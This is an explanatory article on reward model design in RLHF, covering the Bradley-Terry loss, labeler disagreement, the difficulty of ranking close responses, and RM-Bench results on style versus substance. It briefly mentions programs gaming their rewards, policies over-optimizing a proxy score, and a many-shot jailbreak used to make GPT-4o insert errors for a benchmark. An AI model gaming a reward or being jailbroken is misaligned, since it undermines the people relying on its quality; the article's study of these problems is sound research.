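# Reward model design in RLHF: tracking quality and ranking close responses

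## What a reward model does in RLHF, and the two things asked of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose among candidate answers when a user asks a question, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*. In all of these uses the score stands in for quality, so it has to track quality itself rather than something that often accompanies it, such as length. The reward model also has to rank responses that are close in quality, because a competent language model's answers to the same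 prompt mostly are.

In *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example of a reward model failing both requirements at once. They used a publicly available reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, got 4.48. A version made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" got 4.47. A longer version with the same error and an added closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66.

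The gap of 0.01 is a failure to separate close responses. The order is right, but the margin is so small that a trivial rewording might reverse it. The gap of 0.18 in favor of the longer wrong answer is a failure to track quality. Liu and colleagues attribute it to length, since the extra clause doesn't correct the error. A reward model can have either fault without the other. One that scored by length alone would separate many responses by wide margins but in the wrong order. One that gave all three answers 4.5 would never favor the wrong answer, but its scores would provide no guidance.

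### Why people compare answers instead of writing a formula

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward that its designer has defined in advance. Sometimes the reward is easy to define, as in Lambert's (2025) example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* of a thermostat that gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. But nobody knows how to write the reward for a table-cleaning robot as a function of its sensor readings, and a formula for "a helpful answer" would be harder still. A formula that is only roughly right can do damage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists programs that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

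Training a model to imitate human demonstrations instead requires people who can do the task well, and the model then struggles to outperform them. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. To score answers from 1 to 10, a labeler has to apply the same standard across thousands of them, but a comparison only requires saying which of two is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than numerical scores.

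Even comparisons are too slow to steer training directly, because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and supplies the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used one to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, and labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

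RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often reward correctness directly. According to Lambert, RLHF is used where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Developers make it by fine-tuning a model that has learned to continue text on examples of good answers. This fine-tuned model is called the starting policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for what is being trained, which here is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt.

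To collect comparisons, developers then sample two or more responses to a prompt, mostly from the policy itself, and a labeler picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model in which the last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair scores higher than the rejected one, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends on the gap between the two scores. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and the correct cat answer's score of 4.48 is neither high nor low in itself. Although the reward model is trained on pairs, it can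 score a single response on its own.

In the last step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and no person takes part. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]
$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r(x,y)$ its score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer sets. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a charge for moving away from the starting policy, and its unit of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

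$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the starting policy gave a response one time in a hundred and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the response scores at least that much above the starting policy's average. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a far lower $\beta$, 0.01 for its smaller chat models and 0.005 for its larger ones.

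The KL penalty helps the policy keep abilities it already had. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Further from that text, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

RLHF usually uses policy gradient algorithms to update the language model, or policy, based on scores. The policy generates one or more responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly the expected score for that prompt. If a response scores above the baseline, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response more probable in that context, with larger adjustments for larger margins. If the response scores below the baseline, its tokens become less probable. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process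 repeats. Three common algorithms, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline and limit the size of each update.

The three cat answers, treated as one such batch, have an average score of 4.54. The correct answer scores 0.06 below that average, the answer with the one-word error 0.07 below, and the longer wrong answer 0.12 above. A training step on this batch would therefore make the longer wrong answer more likely, and would discourage the correct answer almost as much as the answer with the one-word error.

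A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With the cat answers, best-of-3 returns the longer wrong one. A larger N selects more strongly and moves the results further from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives their KL divergence from that policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected responses. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model were trained this way.

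Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any transformation of the scores that keeps the order also keeps the best response on top. This holds exactly for best-of-N, but policy gradient methods also use the size of the differences between scores, so two reward models with identical rankings can train a policy differently.

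### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training increases, and the gold reward is the true quality that score stands for. With real users, the gold reward is something like careful human judgment, which is expensive to collect. To learn when the two diverge, a researcher would need a large number of new human labels at many points along a training run, for every reward model under study.

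To avoid the cost of human labeling, Gao and colleagues used a model to label responses instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores during optimization. The gold model was not used in the optimization, so its score could serve as an independent measure of the outcome.

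This design is still standard, though the models are now larger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

The design measures how well one model recovers another's scores, so the gold model's errors count as correct. If URM-LLaMa-3-8B had been the gold model, the longer wrong answer about the cat would have counted as the best of the three, and a proxy that had learned to reward length would have looked accurate. Gao and colleagues' labels are also cleaner than human ones because they never contradict the gold score, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.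 The 2026 study also tests proxies trained on noisy preferences. Simulated-gold experiments are therefore good evidence of how a proxy and its target diverge under optimization pressure, but poor evidence of faults that the two models share.

### Ranking accuracy and the trouble with close pairs

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing would average 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between scores, so the pair of cat answers that scored 4.48 and 4.47 counts as a full success. The other pair counts as a failure because the longer, wrong answer scored higher than the correct one, so the model's accuracy on the two pairs is 50%.

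Accuracy also depends on who supplied the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, which is reasonable given how often those labelers disagreed with each other.

Accuracy depends even more on which pairs are in the test. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 98% of easy pairs, where one response is plainly better, but only 50% of close pairs, which is no better than chance. The same model would score about 93% on a test where nine in ten pairs are easy (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 50) and about 55% on a test where nine in ten are close (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 50).

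Tests tend toward the first mixture because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the easy way to build a test is to take the better response from a strong language model and the worse response from a weak one. Policy optimization tends toward the second because all the responses that the reward model has to tell apart come from one policy at one stage of its training, and a competent policy seldom writes both an excellent answer and a hopeless one to the same prompt. As training succeeds, the plainly bad answers disappear first, so the remaining responses are harder to tell apart.

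Real reward models also become less accurate as the two responses get closer in quality, though more gradually. For *Llama 2*, Meta's labelers recorded how much better the preferred response was. The helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs where the preferred response was "significantly better", 67.5% where it was "better", 60.9% where it was "slightly better", and 54.7% where it was "negligibly better" or the labeler was unsure. Overall agreement was 63.2%. Some of that decline must come from the labels, since a labeler's choice is unreliable when the labeler is unsure. *Llama 2* also states that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for the final model. Misranking two nearly equal responses does little harm each time, but such pairs come up constantly while a policy is being trained.

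Razin and colleagues' experiment had no label noise, because a gold model supplied the right order for every pair. One of their reward models, trained entirely on responses from other language models, correctly ordered 76.2% of pairs of such responses, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy it would be used to train. Unfamiliar text explains part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because a reward model trained only on that policy's samples still ordered just 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly.

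## How a score is learned from comparisons, and why close pairs teach it little

Unlike the gold model in Razin and colleagues' experiment, human labelers mislabel some pairs, most often close ones. How much a reward model can learn from such labels depends on its loss, the formula whose value training is meant to reduce.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and its gradient

The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response has a true quality $r$, and that a labeler perceives each quality with some random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking response A over response B is

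$$
P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}
$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula as a special case of a broader model in which a response's quality is a probability distribution. A gap of 0 means labelers split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% choose the better response, and a gap of 4 means 98% do.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each comparison:

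$$
L=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})
$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the result as logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Because the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Each training step therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability the reward model gave to the labeler choosing the rejected response. This factor is 0.12 when the model scores the preferred response 2 higher than the rejected one, and 0.88 when it scores it 2 lower.

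Suppose many people label the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer A. The average push on A's score is $p(1-\sigma(\Delta))-(1-p)\sigma(\Delta)$, which simplifies to $p-\sigma(\Delta)$. This is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so given enough labels, the learned gap $\Delta$ is the log of the odds that people choose A, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a physics question and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to a request for a poem would leave the loss unchanged. This rarely matters for policy gradient methods, whose baseline is specific to each prompt, but it matters when a developer keeps only training data above a fixed score, because no comparison determined how scores for different prompts line up.

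Comparisons also don't determine the unit of the gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) writes the choice probability as $\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)/q(x)\big)$, where $q(x)$ is the noise in judgments about prompt $x$. In this model, 88% of labelers choose the better response whether the gap is 2 and the noise is 1 or the gap is 4 and the noise is 2, so their choices reveal only the ratio of gap to noise.

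A large learned gap may mean that one response is much better, or only that people find the difference easy to see. If 98% of labelers prefer an essay without a spelling mistake to the same essay with one, the learned gap is about 3.9. If another essay makes a far stronger argument than its rival but only 75% of labelers prefer it, the gap is about 1.1. If every labeler agrees, no finite gap fits the data exactly, and the gap keeps growing until training stops or some other constraint limits it.

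### How many labels a close pair needs

The same formula shows how many people would have to label a pair before a majority vote gets the order right.

| True gap | Labelers who choose the better response | Chance that a majority of three is right | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | about 43 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | about 270 |
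| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | about 1,080 |

For small gaps the number needed is roughly $10.8/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the cost.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. When a pair's scores start out equal, each label pushes by 0.5 in one direction or the other. If the true gap is 2, about 88 of 100 labels push the right way and 12 the wrong way, for a net push of 38, give or take 3. If the true gap is 0.2, about 55 push the right way and 45 the wrong way, for a net push of 5, give or take 5, so chance alone could cancel it.

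The same number of labels measures the gap more precisely for a close pair than for a distant one. After $n$ labels, the uncertainty in the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for a close pair and $3.1/\sqrt{n}$ for a pair with a gap of 2. But ranking a close pair correctly requires more precision, because an error of 0.3 can reverse the ranking when the gap is only 0.2, but not when it is 2.

Most datasets have one to five labels per pair, and none has 270. Reward models are possible only because a neural network applies what it learns from one pair to others, so 270 different pairs that differ in the same small way can substitute for 270 labels on one pair. This only helps if the network recognizes what the pairs have in common, and rare kinds of small difference may not appear often enough for the network to learn them.

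The calculation also assumes that labelers' errors are independent and that the average labeler is right. If a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, leads 52% of labelers to choose the worse response, collecting more labels makes the wrong order more certain.

### How often labelers agree

Two labelers who each choose the better response with probability $p$ agree with each other with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This probability is 79% for a score gap of 2 and barely above 50% for a gap of 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time, the rate expected if every pair had a gap of about 1.65.

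Recent studies report lower agreement on harder or more personal tasks. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test built from long research reports, annotators with PhD-level training agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The researchers discarded the cases they still disagreed on. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, although they were more consistent when the arguments differed greatly in quality.

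People do not always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which used personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). The difference is in the direction Bradley-Terry predicts, but with samples this small it could be chance.

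Using an AI model as the labeler reduces the inconsistency, but its choices may differ from people's. In the same study, an AI judge predicted participants' clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both favored the personalized answers far more often than the participants did. Results were better in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns conversations with people who have dementia. There, an AI judge gave the same verdict as the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. A majority is steadier than one individual and therefore easier to match, so the judge's higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than a person.

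### Mistakes and differences in taste

Two labelers may disagree because one of them slipped or guessed, and might choose differently tomorrow. They may also disagree because they want different things, and would each make the same choice again. Collecting more labels averages out the slips but not the differences in taste, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that a single number determines preferences and that it makes no difference who is labeling, and notes that real data often violate these assumptions.

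*JudgeProfile* (2026) offers a way to tell the two apart. Its human raters agreed on only 246 of 396 overall choices (62%) but on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of a single attribute (92%). They mostly saw the same differences between the responses but weighed them differently. Since 21 of the 23 cases were disagreement cases, the figures are weak evidence of how common this is.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets that record each annotator's choice. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref 39% of pairs were divergent, and in HelpSteer2 24% were. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have several. Preferences about length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the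 HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain, but simple mistakes by annotators clearly do not explain most of the divergence.

A single score can't distinguish strong disagreement among labelers from a slight preference they all share. Suppose that 55% of labelers strongly prefer a short answer and 45% strongly prefer a long one. The Bradley-Terry loss is minimized at a score gap of 0.2, the same gap as if everyone found the short answer very slightly better. Policy training favors the short answer for everyone in both cases, but in the first case nearly half of users get an answer they dislike.

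Many developers make matters worse by taking a majority vote before training, so a 3–2 split enters the data as a plain win. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 this way. One, which learned to predict annotators' ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong and opposite preferences. Its scores barely distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. Bradley-Terry models behaved similarly, and training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem.

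*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a third possibility, that a labeler has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers have documented such answers since the 1960s. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would seldom move an average that far in one direction, so these annotators apparently leaned one way. They might have been careless or held different views from the rest, and in the second case removing them excludes a group's views instead of reducing noise.

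Forcing a choice can also create a winner where people would have accepted several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a question was acceptable, with three participants per question. For 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two of the responses won majority approval. The authors interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of the questions. The count therefore shows that picking one winner discards answers people find acceptable, but not that different groups wanted different answers.

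### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Many labelers record how much better the preferred response is. According to Lambert, developers usually discard this information and keep only the winner. Those who use it have mostly modified the Bradley-Terry loss in one of three ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{margin:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\\
\text{scaled:}\quad & -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\\
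\text{soft label:}\quad & -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)
\end{aligned}
$$

Meta used the margin for *Llama 2* and tried setting $m$ to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A "significantly better" response that already leads by 2 then gets a push of 0.73 instead of 0.12, so training keeps widening the gap. For a "negligibly better" response, the margin is 0 and the push stays the same. The margin improved accuracy mostly on pairs that were easy to separate. Meta removed it for the next generation because it helped less once there was more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several margin-type losses on a 27-billion-parameter model and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss worked best overall.

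The scaled loss, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, counts a pair graded "slightly better" a third as much as one graded "much better". The model therefore learns less from close pairs, which limits the harm from unreliable labels. Of the three methods, only the soft label sets a small target for the score gap in a close pair. With $p$ at 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest, training aims for gaps of 2.9 and 0.6 respectively.

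Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all of these numbers by hand, without any account of how people assign grades. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible gaps into segments, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries together with the scores. If $\zeta_k$ is the boundary at which grade $k$ begins, the probability that a labeler gives grade $k$ to a pair with gap $\Delta$ is

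$$
P(k\mid\Delta)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)
$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A "slightly better" label now tells the model that the gap is probably small, whereas the ordinary loss would keep pushing it wider. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the scores and boundaries can grow without limit if the model fits all of its data, so they add a penalty on large boundaries.

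An 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 with the ordinal loss made 282 errors on the RewardBench benchmark, against 433 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The average score gap on the pairs it got wrong also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, though part of that drop may only be a difference of scale, because the penalty on boundaries also keeps the scores compact. The ordinal method's average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels at random.

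These are overall results. For close pairs, the paper's best evidence comes from RM-Bench's "normal" pairs, in which the two answers share a style and one contains a small error. Afsharrad and colleagues trained six combinations of base model and dataset with the margin, scaled, soft-label and ordinal losses, but not the plain one. The better-performing version of the ordinal loss beat the other three in four of the six combinations, by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and trailed the margin loss in the other two, by 0.5 and 3.3 points. On RM-Bench's "hard" pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, it beat all three in only two of the six. The gain on close pairs is therefore small and depends on the base model and dataset.

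Khorasani and colleagues combine a margin with their estimate of how noisy each prompt is, giving the loss $-\log\sigma\big((\Delta-m)/q(x)\big)$. They apply it to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A version that also corrects for length won 68.00% and 65.31% of comparisons with the ordinary method on two sets of prompts, as judged by a Skywork reward model. The noise estimate seems to help, since in a separate test the policy trained with it won 57.69% of comparisons against one trained with the same noise level for every prompt. They did not report results for close pairs separately.

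### Ties, filters and curated data

Some pairs are so close that a labeler would rather call them equal. In a common extension of Bradley-Terry, the Rao-Kupper model, the chance that A wins is $\sigma(\Delta-\log k)$, the chance that B wins is $\sigma(-\Delta-\log k)$, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. This is ordinal regression with three grades. With $k=5$, two equally good responses tie 67% of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, uses a tie-aware loss with this value of $k$. The ordinary loss often gave tied pairs large score gaps, while the tie-aware loss kept those gaps near zero and left wide gaps on the clear pairs. The tie-aware loss therefore teaches the model to recognize equal responses, but not to order two that differ slightly.

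More often, developers leave doubtful pairs out. Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments because the others were too inconsistent. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the pair if even those three differed widely, and did not train on pairs whose average was a tie.

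Such filtering produces high agreement figures. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and gives large disagreements more weight. Kappa was 0.890 for the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest ratings and reviewed the annotations. Part of the rise is automatic, because keeping the closest ratings increases agreement even when people choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three will always make the same choice.

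Filtering by agreement also removes many of the close pairs, the kind a trained policy produces. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the reward model trains on fewer fine distinctions. Wang and colleagues' best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a record when they appeared. That result reflects both the new data and a 70-billion-parameter base model, so we can't tell from it whether filtering helped or hurt on close pairs.

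Another option is to make each label more reliable. If better information raises the share of labelers who choose the right response from 55% to 75%, a 95% chance of ranking the pair correctly takes 9 labels instead of about 270. This works when there is a fact to find. The true and false explanations of Schrödinger's cat look almost identical, and hurried labelers might well split evenly between them, but a single labeler who looks up "superposition" can tell which is true.

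Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built the largest curated preference dataset at the time partly on this principle. They started from 40 million public comparisons and worked in two stages:

1. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines, code execution and AI assistants, with written guidelines for each pair. A reward model trained on the data so far was then tested on these human-checked labels. For each pair it got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer for a pair it got right, and fewest when it was confident. A group of language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The team repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
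2. In the second stage, no people took part. The team kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with the reward model and had language models relabel the rest. They also trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels and used it to screen the data for consistency. About 26 million pairs remained.

The retrieval rule devotes more effort to pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence, instead of filtering them out. The final models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so their improvement over earlier models did not come from a new loss function.

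In tests on the first round of curation, the reward model improved most when annotators had guidelines, search and other tools. It started from a benchmark average of 71.0. Curation by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised that by 0.4 points, which is within the noise because the subsets of data used in the comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. Adding the guidelines raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search and other tools raised it to 3.2. Curation by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. In a larger test, 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the starting model.

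All these gains are averages over several benchmarks, and the team did not measure how each step affected close pairs. RM-Bench, the one benchmark with nearly identical answers, also varies their style, so even the final models' scores on it depend on more than spotting small errors.

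## When reward models score style instead of substance

RM-Bench varies style because many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident or more agreeable, whether or not they are better. In much preference data, these features accompany quality, since a careful answer is often longer than a careless one, so a reward model that relies on them ranks many pairs correctly. It makes mistakes when the worse response has more of these features, especially if the two responses are close in substance.

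### Why style is easier to learn than correctness

Suppose that the gap between two scores is the sum of a part for substance and a part for length:

$$
\Delta=\Delta_{\text{substance}}+b\,\Delta_{\text{length}}
$$

Suppose labelers choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and that early in training the reward model can't yet detect any other difference. If we count the longer response in each pair as one unit longer, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the weight on length, $b$, satisfies $\sigma(b)=0.6$, so $b$ is about 0.41. Every pair of unequal length helps set this weight, whatever its subject. The reward model can't learn correctness from a single weight in this way, because spotting an error in an answer about tax law takes different knowledge from spotting one in an answer about physics.

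A length bonus of 0.41 can't reverse the order of two responses when the reward model scores the better one 2 points higher on substance. When that gap is only 0.3, the worse response wins by 0.11 if it is the longer one. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the wrong word lowered the score by 0.01 points and the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily stop a reward model from scoring style instead of substance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features such as length carry some information about quality, and that comparisons alone don't always show whether people value a feature or something that tends to come with it.

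### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench so that style and substance vary independently. For the chat part, they had GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a many-shot jailbreak to make it insert factual errors into its own answers. A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt of examples that leads a model to do what it would normally refuse. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and each altered version was wrong.

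For the math and code parts, the researchers didn't insert errors. They had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times, then used known answers or unit tests to pick one right and one wrong attempt. In the safety part, some questions only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the better response answers them while the worse one refuses. Other requests are truly harmful, and the better response refuses while the worse one, written by an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, complies. These are the only pairs whose responses come from different models. The final dataset has 129 prompts for chat, 228 for code, 529 for math and 441 for safety.

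GPT-4o's answers are detailed by default and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had it write two more versions of each response, one with the formatting removed and one condensed to the key information. Pairing three versions of the better response with three of the worse gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| Style of the better response | Worse response is short | Worse response is detailed | Worse response is detailed and formatted |
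|---|---|---|---|
| Short | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three cells, and the overall score is the average of those three accuracies. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. A model that scored by style alone would get nearly 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal pairs and nearly 0% on hard pairs. Its overall score would be about 50%, the same as guessing, so the three separate accuracies matter more than their average.

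In the normal chat pairs, the wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a reward model that favors length will misrank some of these pairs too. The contrast in style also varies by domain. The formatted correct answers are about ten times as long as the short ones in chat (423 tokens against 40), but only 1.3 times as long in code (664 against 503).

### RM-Bench scores from 2024 to 2026

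| Reward model | Tested in | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
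| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Experimental version of the same model | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The original test in 2024 covered nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best average, 70.1%, ordered only 46.6% of hard pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. On hard pairs in math and code it got 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually gave the higher score to a wrong answer in a more elaborate style. Other models did better on hard pairs, including SOLAR, a chat model that reached 69.4%. It got only 57.5% on easy pairs, so it apparently favored plainer answers.

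Scoring correctness and verbosity separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores each response on both, so correct answers should get higher correctness scores than wrong ones at any length. Liu and colleagues saw this only in the safety part. In math and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so the separate score was of little use for telling them apart.

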